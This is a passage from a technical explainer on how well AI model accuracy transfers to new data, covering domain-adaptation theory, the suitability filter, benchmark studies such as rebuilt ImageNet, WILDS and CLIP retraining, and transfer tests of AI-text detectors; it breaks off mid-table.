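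The omitted sampling term loosens the bound further. Its size depends on how flexible the classifiers are. For a linear classifier with 1,600 features, like those in the experiment, the developer would need roughly 420 million unlabelled examples from each domain to reduce the term to five percentage points. The experiment had between 5,000 and 6,000 for each product type. The bound is much more useful for explaining what can go wrong than for producing numbers to advertise.

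### What no method can guarantee

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that, at least in the worst case, a cleverer method can't avoid any of the terms in the bound. The paper considers methods that learn from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, and three assumptions that might make success possible: low divergence, low λ, and covariate shift. Low divergence and low λ together are enough, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not.

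This is surprising, because covariate shift sounds like a strong assumption. If identical images get identical diagnoses everywhere, what could go wrong?

In one example, every case lies on a mark of a very finely divided ruler. All source cases lie on odd-numbered marks and have the answer "no", and all target cases lie on even-numbered marks and have the answer "yes". Covariate shift holds because no mark has two different answers. The classifiers answer "yes" below some cut-off point and "no" above it. They can barely separate the two sets because the marks alternate so finely. But a classifier that has learned to answer "no" everywhere is wrong on essentially every target case.

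The general proof uses two possible targets that give the learner identical data but have opposite answers on the even marks. Any classifier the method outputs has error rates on the two targets that add up to 100%, so it gets at least half the cases wrong on one of them. Therefore, for any method and any amount of data, there is a target on which the method has at least a 50% chance of doing no better than a coin toss.

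The example matters in practice because two hospitals will almost never produce exactly the same image, so the assumption that identical images get identical diagnoses rarely applies. Developers need the stronger assumption that similar images get similar diagnoses, which depends on what counts as similar.

The same work shows that re-weighting, a popular method in which developers give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target data, can increase error. It describes two tasks with identical training data and identical unlabelled target data. Re-weighting cuts the target error from 100% to essentially zero in one task and raises it from zero to nearly 100% in the other. The result depends on whether the labels in the target region match those in the source, which the developer can't check without target labels.

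Another common approach is to train a model so that its internal features look the same for source and target inputs. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is low, but the model still fails on the target. Even when strong assumptions make learning possible, Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that the amount of data required can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs gets larger, although much of it can be unlabelled.

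All of these are worst-case results, so they don't show that models usually fail on new data. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues say that adapting to new data works in practice. The true labels aren't chosen to make a model fail. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) therefore assumes that if every reasonably simple labelling rule that fits the source data implies low error on the target, then low error is more likely than a very complicated true rule. That seems sensible, and because the bound rests on one stated assumption, people can look for cases where it would fail. But the assumption could be wrong, hence the "almost" in the title. Observed relationships between accuracy on old and new data can also support such assumptions, but they can't prove them.

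### The suitability filter

With a specific assumption about the shift, recent methods can estimate a model's accuracy on new data. The simplest ones use the model's confidence. Garg and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the share of held-back source images below it equals the model's error rate, which is 2% in the X-ray example. If 9% of the clinic's images fall below that threshold, they estimate the accuracy there at 91%. In their experiments, this was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods, but they also prove that it must fail for some shifts.

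Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, address a question closer to a buyer's: has accuracy on my data fallen by more than an acceptable margin? For the clinic, the procedure would go like this:

1. The clinic sends a representative sample of its images, without diagnoses, and the two sides agree on a margin, say five percentage points.
2. For each image, the company computes a dozen signals from the model's output, such as its highest confidence and the gap between its top two answers.
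3. Using labelled images from the original hospitals that it kept out of both training and testing, the company fits a simple formula (a logistic regression) that turns these signals into a probability that the model is right.
4. The company applies the formula to its test images and to the clinic's images, and averages the probabilities for each. These averages are its estimates of accuracy in the two places.
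5. A statistical test starts from the presumption that the clinic's average is more than five points lower. If the data are strong enough to reject this, the filter returns "suitable". Otherwise it returns "inconclusive".

The last step puts the burden of proof on whoever claims the model works, much as the FTC's substantiation rule does. If there are too few images, the result is "inconclusive", not a pass. With the usual 5% significance level, the test should wrongly approve an unsuitable model at most 5% of the time.

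This guarantee depends on calibration, which means that the estimated probabilities match the real accuracy on average. They have to match at the clinic as well as at the original hospitals, or else the company must know the size of the error and correct the margin for it:

corrected margin = margin + (estimated − true accuracy at source) − (estimated − true accuracy at target)

Suppose the formula correctly estimates the model's accuracy at the original hospitals as 98%. At the clinic it estimates 96%, but the true accuracy is only 85%. Without a correction, 96% is within five points of 98%, so with enough images the filter returns "suitable" for a model that has lost 13 points. The corrected margin adds the formula's overestimate at the hospitals (0 points) and subtracts its overestimate at the clinic (11 points), giving 5 + 0 − 11 = −6 points. The clinic's estimate would have to exceed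 104%, so the model can't pass.

But the correction requires the true accuracy at the clinic, which is unknown. Pouget and colleagues acknowledge that they can give no guarantee without a bound on the calibration error, and they propose that the company periodically collect a small labelled sample from a potential user. That sample would also give a direct estimate of the model's accuracy. With 200 labelled images and an accuracy of 85%, the standard error would be about 2.5 points. The filter is therefore best seen as a way to get more information from a small labelled test by adding many unlabelled images.

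Calibration can be easier if the company assumes that the clinic's patients resemble some subgroup of the original hospitals' patients. It can then calibrate the formula separately for many subgroups in its own data. This might work for a clinic with older patients, but probably not for one with a new type of scanner.

The researchers ran their experiments without the correction, since labelled user data may not be available in practice, and the filter still did well. On a collection of satellite images from different years and regions, they set the permitted fall in accuracy to zero. Accuracy fell by more than three points in about 8,400 of nearly 29,000 trials, and the filter never passed the model in any of these. It did pass some models with smaller falls, and it often returned "inconclusive" when accuracy had risen slightly. The trials reuse 46 sets of user images and three trained models,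 so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent trials would. They are good evidence that confidence remains informative under the changes found in this collection of images.

The filter is meant for covariate shift and doesn't cover label shift. It also assumes that the user's sample is representative, and it concerns average accuracy, so it could pass a model that fails badly on a small group of patients. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped, the pictures and the model's confidence would be the same as before, and the filter would pass a model with 2% accuracy.

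### Goodman's riddle

The puzzle of the green and "grue" emeralds raises the same problem without probabilities. Both words fit the emeralds examined so far, just as every value of u from 0 to 1 fits the X-ray model's test results.

Nelson Goodman's own answer was that people are entitled to extend "green" to new emeralds because the word is entrenched, meaning that they have a long history of successfully extending it to new cases. Entrenchment is less helpful with AI. The description "can read chest X-rays" has a good record when applied to radiologists, who can usually read another hospital's images too. It has no such record for a new model, which may reach the same answers as radiologists in a different way.

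Reynolds draws a more modest lesson from the puzzle, that evaluators should state exactly how they are extending a result so that others can look for evidence against it. A model that passes tests in law, mathematics and coding might have general ability, or it might just be good at short, self-contained questions in familiar formats. Evaluators could check which by changing the format or testing the intended use directly, rather than by adding a fourth subject.

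### Results that don't join up

The two imagined studies of the X-ray model, one with radiologists and one without, did not support a joint conclusion because they measured different things. Reynolds gives another invented example, from law. A model answers 90% of questions correctly when given the relevant texts, and lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in drafts from a product that searches for its own sources. The reviewed drafts could still be unreliable, because the product might miss a controlling case on 20% of requests. Neither study would reveal this problem, since the model's test involved no searching and the lawyers checked only the citations in front of them.

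Reynolds's remedy is to describe the start and end of each inference under five headings: the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome, and the period. Here the object changes from a model to a product with a search tool, and the outcome from correct answers to fabricated citations. If two studies differ under any heading, an inference from one to the other needs evidence that the difference doesn't matter.

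Even when all five match, the combination can fail. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of defective drafts on average, across two systems that produce equal numbers of drafts. The better-scoring system mostly leaves out relevant cases, which are hard to notice, while the other mostly invents citations, which are easy to check. With illustrative numbers:

| | Higher-scoring system | Lower-scoring system |
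|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts per 100 | 10 | 40 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 50% | 100% |
| Predicted defects after review, using the 90% average | 1 | 4 |
| Actual defects after review | 5 | 0 |

Reviewers catch 45 of the 50 defective drafts, so the 90% catch rate is correct. But a buyer who combined that rate with the benchmark result would choose the wrong system.

One objection is that none of this is new. In educational testing, Michael Kane had already argued that validity belongs to a particular interpretation and use of a score, and that every inference and assumption behind it needs support. Reynolds concedes that Kane's approach allows for assumptions about how inferences join, and says that the principle does not fill a gap in it. The reply is that Kane's rule about a chain being only as strong as its weakest link assumes the studies already form a chain. With AI, different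 organisations produce the studies and someone else combines them later, so whether they form a chain is a separate question, which the five headings offer a systematic way to check.

This defends the audit's usefulness more than its originality, and the usefulness is still unproven. Reynolds's worked example uses constructed results, and Reynolds calls for studies of whether evaluators who use the audit catch more errors. Reynolds also notes that an evaluator can rescue a failed claim by narrowing it until it passes. For a seller, that would often be an improvement, as long as the seller narrows the advertisement too.

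### Who has to supply the evidence

The quantities missing from the theory (u, λ, and the calibration error at the clinic) all concern the place of use. The developer usually can't measure them without help, which is a good reason to divide the work as Reynolds proposes.

Developers should disclose the exact version they tested, the prompts, tools and scoring rules they used, the known failures, and the product changes that would invalidate the result. They should also keep results for individual test items, because averages can hide changes in the scores on those items. Reynolds cites an experiment in which researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Average scores typically moved by less than one percentage point, but scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven.

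Deployers, the organisations that use the model, have to supply the evidence that only they have access to. A hospital can sample its own patients, establish the right diagnoses independently of the model, and record what happens after a doctor has reviewed the output. If that local test goes well, it can justify using the model there, whether or not the developer's benchmark predicted the result, but it doesn't make the benchmark's broader claim true.

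Deployers are responsible for their own decisions, while developers are responsible for the uses they advertise and for foreseeable failures in how the model works with the customer's procedures. Reynolds thinks a developer that can't foresee the details of every workplace is entitled only to a narrower claim. A single clinic can test whether the X-ray model works on its own patients, but not whether it works in "all hospitals". The company that made that claim would have to gather results from a wide range of hospitals or change the wording.

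## Benchmark experiments on changed data

Theory describes the worst case, which real data rarely reach. To measure how much accuracy models lose in practice, researchers train many models on one dataset and test them all on labelled data from another source. Most of these experiments use images because large labelled image collections are public.

### Rebuilding ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in a thousand categories, and for years it was the standard test of image recognition. By 2019, researchers had been tuning models against the same test images for almost a decade, so the high scores might have reflected familiarity with those images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new test set the same way as the old one. They took photographs uploaded to the same website,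 Flickr, in a similar period, and hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick out the ones that showed the right object. The workers' instructions closely followed the originals.

Every model did worse on the 10,000 new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points for most models, and the best one went from 83% to 72%. These drops are too large to be due to chance, because the sampling error on 10,000 images is at most about one point either way.

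The ranking of the models hardly changed on the new images, and each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new one. If tuning had inflated the old scores, the newest models should have gained the least on the new images, since they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues can't rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount, but they think it more likely that the new images are slightly harder.

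They had some direct evidence for this. For each photograph, they knew what share of the workers had picked it as showing the object. From the same pool of candidates, they built three test sets with different shares:

| How they chose the images | Average share of workers who picked them | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| To match the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
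| The most often picked | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three sets come from the same website and have correct labels. The 14-point difference in accuracy between the first and the last is about as large as the difference between the best and worst neural networks in the study, excluding the oldest design and a few that match it. Someone could raise the accuracy figure by choosing clearer photographs, without improving the model or mislabelling anything.

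Recht and colleagues also rebuilt the test set of CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories, and models' accuracy was 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new version. The new images don't seem to be harder for people, since average human accuracy in a small comparison was about the same on both versions.

### Hospitals, cameras and wheat fields

The rebuilt ImageNet was an attempt to change nothing. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets in which the data change as they might for a real customer, with new hospitals, countries, users or cameras. Here are five of them, with ordinary training:

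| Task | What changes | Score on familiar data | Score on changed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | Another hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Detecting heads of wheat | Another continent | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Completing computer code | Other codebases | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Flagging toxic comments | Worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |

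WILDS is good evidence that ordinary changes can cause large drops in accuracy, but its figures can't be used to estimate how much models usually lose. Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large drops, and left out changes that they found made little difference, such as new locations for models that recognise objects in driving footage and new users for models that rate Yelp reviews.

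A model's score can also drop on new data either because the data differs from what it trained on or because the data is harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out. A model might do badly there even if it had trained on local images. To separate the two effects, Koh and colleagues trained a second model on a mixture that included images from the new region, and tested both models on the same new images. The second model scored 63.3% and the first 49.6%, so the gap of almost 14 points came from the training data. For the tumour slides, the two scores come from different test images, so some of the 23-point gap could reflect harder slides at the new hospital.

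The cause matters much less to the new hospital than to a developer, who wants to know whether more varied training data would help. The model is right 70% of the time at that hospital whatever the cause.

Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods designed to make models more robust to such changes. The methods gave a clear improvement only on the toxic comments, where the best one raised the score for the worst group from 56% to 70%. On the tumour slides, all three had lower average scores than ordinary training. A seller who says a model was "trained for robustness" therefore still needs to test it.

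### Accuracy on the line

Although the drops vary from dataset to dataset, they are often very regular across models. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models to study this. For each pair of datasets, they made a plot as follows:

1. Train many models on data from one source, varying their design, size, settings and amount of training data.
2. Test each model on held-out data from that source and on data from a different one.
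3. Draw each model as a point, with its score on the familiar data on the horizontal axis and its score on the new data on the vertical axis.

They also used the probit function to stretch both axes near 0% and 100%, because going from 98% to 99% accuracy halves the number of errors, while going from 50% to 51% barely changes it.

In many cases the points fall almost exactly on a straight line. Miller and colleagues report an R², the share of the variation in the new scores that the line accounts for, of 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet and 0.984 for the WILDS satellite images. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the answers of the most similar training examples, fell on the same lines as modern neural networks. This pattern is much tighter than the Ben-David bound would suggest, since the bound only limits how far apart the two scores can be.

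The ImageNet line is nearly straight even without stretching the axes. Recht and colleagues give it as

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

A model that scores 80% on the old test should score about 68.6% on the new one. To score 80% on the new test, a model would need about 90.3% on the old one, where the best model in the study scored 82.9%.

This is useful for choosing between models, because the one with the better internal score will probably also be better on the new data. But even though the drop is predictable, a company that advertises 80% on the basis of the old test would be wrong by more than 11 points on new photographs from the same website. It could advertise the corrected figure, but only after somebody had tested a number of models on labelled new data to fit the line. The line also differs between datasets, with a slope of 1.69 for CIFAR-10 instead of 1.11.

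Training on more data from the same source raised models' scores on both the original and the changed data, but the models stayed on the same line relating the two scores. Training first on a different collection moved models to a different line in some cases but not in others.

Why should there be a line at all? Recht and colleagues suggest a simple model, which they offer as a possible mechanism and not as the true explanation. Every image has a difficulty and every classifier has a skill s, and the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

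accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. The probit is the inverse of Φ, so on the stretched axes accuracy is a linear function of skill for any test set, and the scores on any two test sets form a line.

For example, suppose difficulty has a variance of 1 on both test sets and an average of 0 on the old one and 0.5 on the new one. A classifier with a skill of 1.2 then goes from 80% to 69% accuracy, and one with a skill of 2 goes from 92% to 86%. The better classifier loses less accuracy, and their order stays the same.

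All of this assumes that the same skill works on both the original and the new data. Two classifiers can get the same score on the original data by using different image features, and if only some of those features are reliable on the new data, their scores there can differ widely. Something like this may have happened with the tumour slides, where Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on slides from the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. The linear relationship also broke down for some artificial changes. When the researchers added random speckle to the CIFAR-10 images, R² was only 0.44.

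### Estimating the drop without labels

Drawing the line normally requires the right answers for the new data, which a company may not have. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found that in some cases it works to compare neural networks with each other instead. Two networks agree on an image if they give the same answer, right or wrong, so agreement can be measured without knowing the right answers.

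For many pairs of networks, they plotted agreement on familiar data against agreement on new data. Whenever the networks' accuracies on the two kinds of data formed a clear line, the agreements did too, and the two lines had almost the same slope and intercept. The company with the X-ray model could therefore run several networks on a clinic's undiagnosed images, draw the agreement line, and use it to convert the model's accuracy on internal data into an estimate of its accuracy at the clinic.

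For a network with 60% accuracy on familiar WILDS satellite images, the agreement line gives an estimate of 55% accuracy on the new ones, and the true accuracy line gives 53%. Where the agreements formed a line, the method's average error was at most two percentage points.

The agreement plot also gives some warning when the method fails. For the tumour slides, R² was 0.26 for accuracy and 0.23 for agreement, so a developer could see from the scattered agreements that the estimate was unreliable. The method works only for neural networks, because with older kinds of model the agreements often follow a different line from the accuracies.

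Baek and colleagues found this pattern in experiments and describe it as unintuitive. It can't hold for every change in the data, since Garg and colleagues proved that the same unlabelled data can be consistent with different accuracies. For example, swapping the true labels "cat" and "dog" could change the models' accuracy but would leave the agreement between their predictions unchanged.

### When the better models do worse

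A line can also slope downwards, so that a better internal score predicts a worse score elsewhere. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) produced this effect deliberately in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They trained more than 400 networks on satellite images, arranging the training data so that the region of the world was a clue to the right answer and corrupting labels with a probability of one half. Among the networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on the training distribution went with lower accuracy on the new data.

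This happens because a wrong label is unrelated to the subject of the picture, so a network can fit it only by relying on incidental details, which may change in a new place. With clean labels, the line sloped upwards as usual. It also sloped upwards, though less clearly, for networks that had not fully fitted the noisy labels, for example because the researchers had stopped training early.

More training data doesn't necessarily fix this. In a simulation with simple linear models and some wrong labels, a larger training set increased accuracy on familiar data but reduced it on new data, because a larger set with the same error rate contains more wrong labels to memorise.

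Sanyal and colleagues added both the label errors and the misleading clue themselves, and most developers would presumably notice if half of their labels were wrong. The experiments show that the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy can change from positive to negative, and they suggest why, but they don't estimate how often this happens in practice.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for reversals in existing benchmarks, without adding any errors. They suspected that an upward line for a whole dataset could hide a large group of examples with a downward one. Their method for finding such groups is called OODSelect. For chest X-rays, it went like this:

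1. They trained 1,800 models to tell X-rays with an abnormality from those without one, using images from four public collections, and measured each model's accuracy on held-out images from those collections.
2. They ran the models on 71,433 images from a fifth collection, and recorded a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one.
3. They gave every new image a weight between 0 and 1, and used an optimisation algorithm to adjust the weights so as to make this quantity as small as possible:

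   correlation between internal accuracy and accuracy on the weighted images + λ × (S − sum of weights)²

The second part is a penalty, with strength λ, that keeps the number of selected images close to a target S. The correlation was measured again on models that were not used to choose the images.

Across all the new images, the correlation between the models' internal accuracy and their accuracy on the new images was 0.86. On a selected subset of 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, it was −0.60, so models that were more accurate on familiar data tended to be less accurate on this subset.

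It may seem impossible for the overall trend to go up when it goes down on most of the images. An invented example with two models shows how it can happen:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on familiar images | 80% | 85% |
| Accuracy on the selected 77% of new images | 70% | 68% |
| Accuracy on the other 23% | 60% | 85% |
| Accuracy on all new images | 68% | 72% |

The stronger model gains so much on the smaller group that it performs better overall. The actual drops on the selected images might be larger or smaller than the two points here, because a correlation shows the direction of a trend but not its size.

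The share of X-rays without an abnormality was almost the same in the subset (39%) as in the whole collection (38%), so a change in class frequency doesn't explain the reversal. The patients differed in other ways, including sex and race. Images labeled with miscellaneous conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs, made up 68% of the subset and 61% of the whole collection.

With 71,433 images to choose from, an algorithm might always find some that make the better models look bad, so Salaudeen and colleagues made several checks. Random subsets of the same size kept the upward trend. Subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so difficult or mislabelled images alone don't produce the reversal. The reversal also persisted, in a weaker form, when the models used to check the images had a completely different design from those used to choose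 them.

These are good reasons to think the result isn't specific to certain models. They don't show whether it is specific to certain images, because the check used new models on the same X-rays. A hospital would want to know which of its future patients belong to the affected group, and a difference between 68% and 61% doesn't help much with that.

The reversed group also varies a lot in size. It was about half of the examples for toxic comments, but only 6% for a dataset where models trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons had to recognise sketches. Still, the X-ray result means a company can't assume its latest model is better for most patients at a new hospital just because its average there is better.

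### Shortcuts and underspecification

Salaudeen and colleagues attribute these reversals to shortcuts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes an example that Winkler and colleagues reported in 2019. A model for diagnosing skin cancer relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had used it to mark the skin around lesions they judged to be cancerous.

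In the training photographs, the ink is excellent evidence. It records the judgement of a doctor who may have known things the photograph doesn't show, so a model that ignored it would do worse on an internal test. But the model is supposed to help the doctor make that judgement, before anyone has drawn on the skin. More photographs from the same clinics would only strengthen the model's reliance on the ink. The developer would need photographs without ink, or from clinics that use it differently.

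D'Amour and colleagues mainly study a different problem, which they call underspecification. The training data often allow many solutions that do equally well on an internal test, and arbitrary details of training determine which one a developer gets.

Researchers trained ten models to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in photographs of the retina. The models had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUROCs were close together on the standard test of 3,712 images, but further apart on 287 images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Some extra variation is normal in a smaller test, but this was more than chance would easily explain (p = 0.007). The researchers also compared the predicted probabilities of two of the models with the actual frequency of disease. The two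 models gave almost identical results for each of the four familiar camera types, but clearly different results for the new one.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with 50 copies of a standard ImageNet model. Their accuracy averaged 75.9% on normal photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Two copies chosen at random would typically differ by about a tenth of a point on the normal photographs and almost three points on the pixelated ones.

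Language models can be underspecified too. D'Amour and colleagues trained five copies of BERT, an early language model, from scratch on the same text from Wikipedia and books, then adapted each copy 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. The researchers then measured how closely each model's associations between gender and occupation followed the share of women in those occupations in the United States. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others, and comparing their accuracy would not have shown which.

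If the training data reward a shortcut, as they did with the ink, every retrained copy will probably have the same fault. With underspecification, each copy may have a different fault. This variation can be useful, because one of the copies may already work well on the new camera without being less accurate on internal tests. A developer could train ten copies, test them all on the new camera and keep the best.

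If a company retrains its model every few months, an old external test may not describe the current version. Even if only the random numbers used in training have changed, the new copy could behave differently on data from outside the training distribution. D'Amour and Heller's later account for general readers, *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (2021), recommends defining stress tests for any system meant for real use. These tests check specific requirements beyond average accuracy, such as working with a new camera.

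Underspecification may partly explain the wide scatter on the tumour slides, but random starting values can't explain all of it, because Miller and colleagues still found a lot of variation after averaging each model over ten training runs.

### Training on the whole web

Another approach is to train on so much varied data that a model rarely encounters anything unfamiliar. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP can sort pictures into categories without further training, by finding the category name that best matches each picture. Models trained on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, usually do badly on sketches and paintings, but CLIP does well on them. Many researchers took this as evidence that it could generalise to unfamiliar kinds of images. But the web is full of sketches and paintings, so CLIP may have trained on them.

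Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested this by removing training images and retraining CLIP. They started with LAION, a public collection of images and captions from the web, removed duplicates to leave about 200 million images, and added the ImageNet training images. For each sketch in a test set, they found the most similar ImageNet training image, then removed every LAION image that resembled the sketch more closely than that image did. The remaining data were no more similar to the test sketches than ImageNet was.

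Removing the closest matches to the sketches, about 8.3 million images, from CLIP's training data lowered its accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet would be expected to get about 14%, given its accuracy on ordinary photographs. CLIP therefore kept most of its advantage.

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, removed the whole category. They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural photographs, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They used these labels to train classifiers, which they applied to the 200 million images with strict thresholds, so that about 98% of the images selected for a category belonged in it. This gave them 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions. They trained CLIP on different mixtures of the same total size,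 and tested it on photographs and renditions after removing wrongly categorised images from the tests:

| 57 million training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| A random sample of the web collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when its training data contained none, but its accuracy on photographs was slightly higher than when it was trained on the random sample.

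The two results are compatible because the studies removed different images. The earlier study removed the images that most resembled particular test sketches. If the test contained a sketch of a dog, the study removed very similar sketches of dogs but could keep sketches of cats and houses. The strictest version of that experiment removed close matches to six test sets at once, yet the later study's classifiers found at least 11 million renditions in the remaining data. CLIP could learn what drawings generally look like from those renditions and what a dog looks like from photographs. It needed many examples of the same kind of image as the test sketches, but not near-copies of them. The earlier paper had warned that it was not measuring performance on a truly new kind of image, because that would require a reliable way to identify every sketch.

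The photographs-only model still did far better than guessing on renditions, so some of its ability carried over. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The 17.8% figure may be slightly too high, since a selection that is 98% photographs could still include about a million other images.

These experiments used at most 57 million training images, and CLIP was trained on several times as many. The loss might be smaller at CLIP's scale, but there was little sign of this. From 4 million to 57 million images, the photographs-only models consistently had around 40% of the comparison models' accuracy on most of the rendition tests.

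A company that sells a model like CLIP can truthfully say that the model recognises sketches, but it has much less reason to cite this as evidence that the model will work on a kind of image that is rare on the web, such as ultrasound scans of aircraft parts. The photographs-only result is a better guide to how the model will perform on such images.

The same uncertainty affects tests of other models that learned from web data. When Salaudeen and colleagues tested such models on their selected chest X-rays, without training them on the task, the correlation was again strongly positive (0.94). They warn against interpreting this as robustness, because the X-ray collections are public and the models may have trained on them. Mayilvahanan and colleagues could resolve this uncertainty for CLIP only because anyone can search LAION, remove images and retrain the model. Customers of a commercial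 language model usually have no such access to its training text, so they can't tell whether a good score on an unusual task shows that the model generalises or that the task was in its training data.

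## Transfer tests of AI-content detectors

Detectors of AI-written text are easier to test on new data than most classifiers because researchers can make labelled examples without hiring anyone to label them. They collect texts that people wrote before chatbots existed and have a language model write a counterpart to each, so they already know which texts are AI-written.

A transfer test uses these examples to fill in a grid. Researchers train a detector on one kind of text from one generator (the language model that wrote the AI half), then test it on that combination and every other one. The test is internal when the training and test combinations match. In the rest of the grid, ideally only one thing differs from training, so researchers know what caused any loss of accuracy.

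### Seven models, four kinds of text

For *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) built an unusually complete dataset, starting with 3,000 human texts from each of four domains: research abstracts, news articles, Amazon reviews and answers to questions. Seven language models, including versions of Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen, wrote a counterpart to each text with each of six prompting strategies, producing 504,000 AI texts. The simplest prompt gave little more than a title and a length. Others included three human examples or a text whose style the model should copy, and one strategy had the model criticise and rewrite its own draft.

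The researchers then deleted giveaways such as "Certainly!", asterisks and unfilled placeholders, which a detector could have used as shortcuts. Length is another shortcut, since chatbots tend to write longer answers than people. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) therefore paired each human answer with an AI answer within 20% of its length. All five of their fine-tuned language models had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on familiar data but still did worse on a collection with a different source and generator.

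Xia and colleagues trained a separate detector for each combination of generator, domain and prompt, 168 in all, and did this with two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa. In internal tests, accuracy was usually above 97% on abstracts, news and reviews. On answers to questions, it ranged from 82% to 100%.

Changing the prompt usually made little difference, except with the prompt that included three human examples. Accuracy fell to 80–89% whether texts generated with that prompt were in the training data or the test data. Some of these texts are hard to classify even when the prompt stays the same. Detectors trained on Llama's three-example news articles were right only 78–79% of the time on other articles of the same kind.

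Detectors trained on text from Qwen or Solar did poorly on text from Llama. Performance was more stable in transfers among the other models.

Accuracy fell most when the domain changed. Detectors trained on research abstracts were as little as 57% accurate on news, where guessing would give 50%. Those trained on reviews or answers to questions did better on news. Workado's detector was also trained on research abstracts, which in this experiment were the worst training data for other kinds of writing.

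### Looking for a cause in the language

To explain the losses, Xia and colleagues measured 80 features of language, such as the share of words that are past-tense verbs. For each feature, they took the difference between human and AI texts in the training data and subtracted the same difference in the test data. If people use the passive voice six points more often than AI does in abstracts, but only one point more often in news, the shift in that feature is five points. They then checked whether accuracy across the grid varied with these shifts.

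When the generator changed, DeBERTa's accuracy correlated most strongly with the past tense (0.42) and RoBERTa's with the pronoun "it" (0.39), so the two may rely on different clues. When the domain changed, the accuracy of both correlated most strongly with the passive voice (about 0.3). Abstracts contain more passives than the other texts, which might be why they make poor training material.

A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in accuracy, though, and with 80 features, a few would show a link by chance. After correcting for this, Xia and colleagues found no feature significantly linked to the losses between domains, which were the largest. For changes of generator, at least 15 features remained significant after the same correction.

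The correlation could also have missed a feature that matters, because the shift from abstracts to news is defined as the exact opposite of the shift from news to abstracts. If a mismatch hurt detection equally in both directions, the two results would cancel out.

Sellers can't yet use a list of linguistic features to predict which kinds of text their detectors will fail on, so they have to test them on each kind. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), which covers Russian texts, gives an example close to Workado's market. A detector trained without any text from OpenAI's models still caught 95% of that text, with 1% false alarms. But when the training data left out SEO text, web copy written to rank high in search results, the detector flagged 31% of human-written SEO text as AI. When the training data left out prose instead, it flagged 9% of human-written prose.

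### The same threshold in five places

In *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026), researchers trained detectors on answers written by people and by ChatGPT. They chose the threshold that gave the best results on held-out examples and kept it for every later test. A company faces the same restriction, since it can choose a detector's threshold only with the data it has.

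On familiar questions and answers, a detector built on the language model BERT had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 98.3%, and one built on RoBERTa had 99.5%. The researchers then ran both on five kinds of text from another collection, which also included other generators:

| Kind of text | BERT: false alarms | BERT: misses | RoBERTa: false alarms | RoBERTa: misses |
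|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 9.9% | 15.3% | 51.6% | 10.7% |
| How-to articles | 6.6% | 31.9% | 49.2% | 20.7% |
| Reddit | 0.9% | 27.6% | 46.1% | 6.2% |
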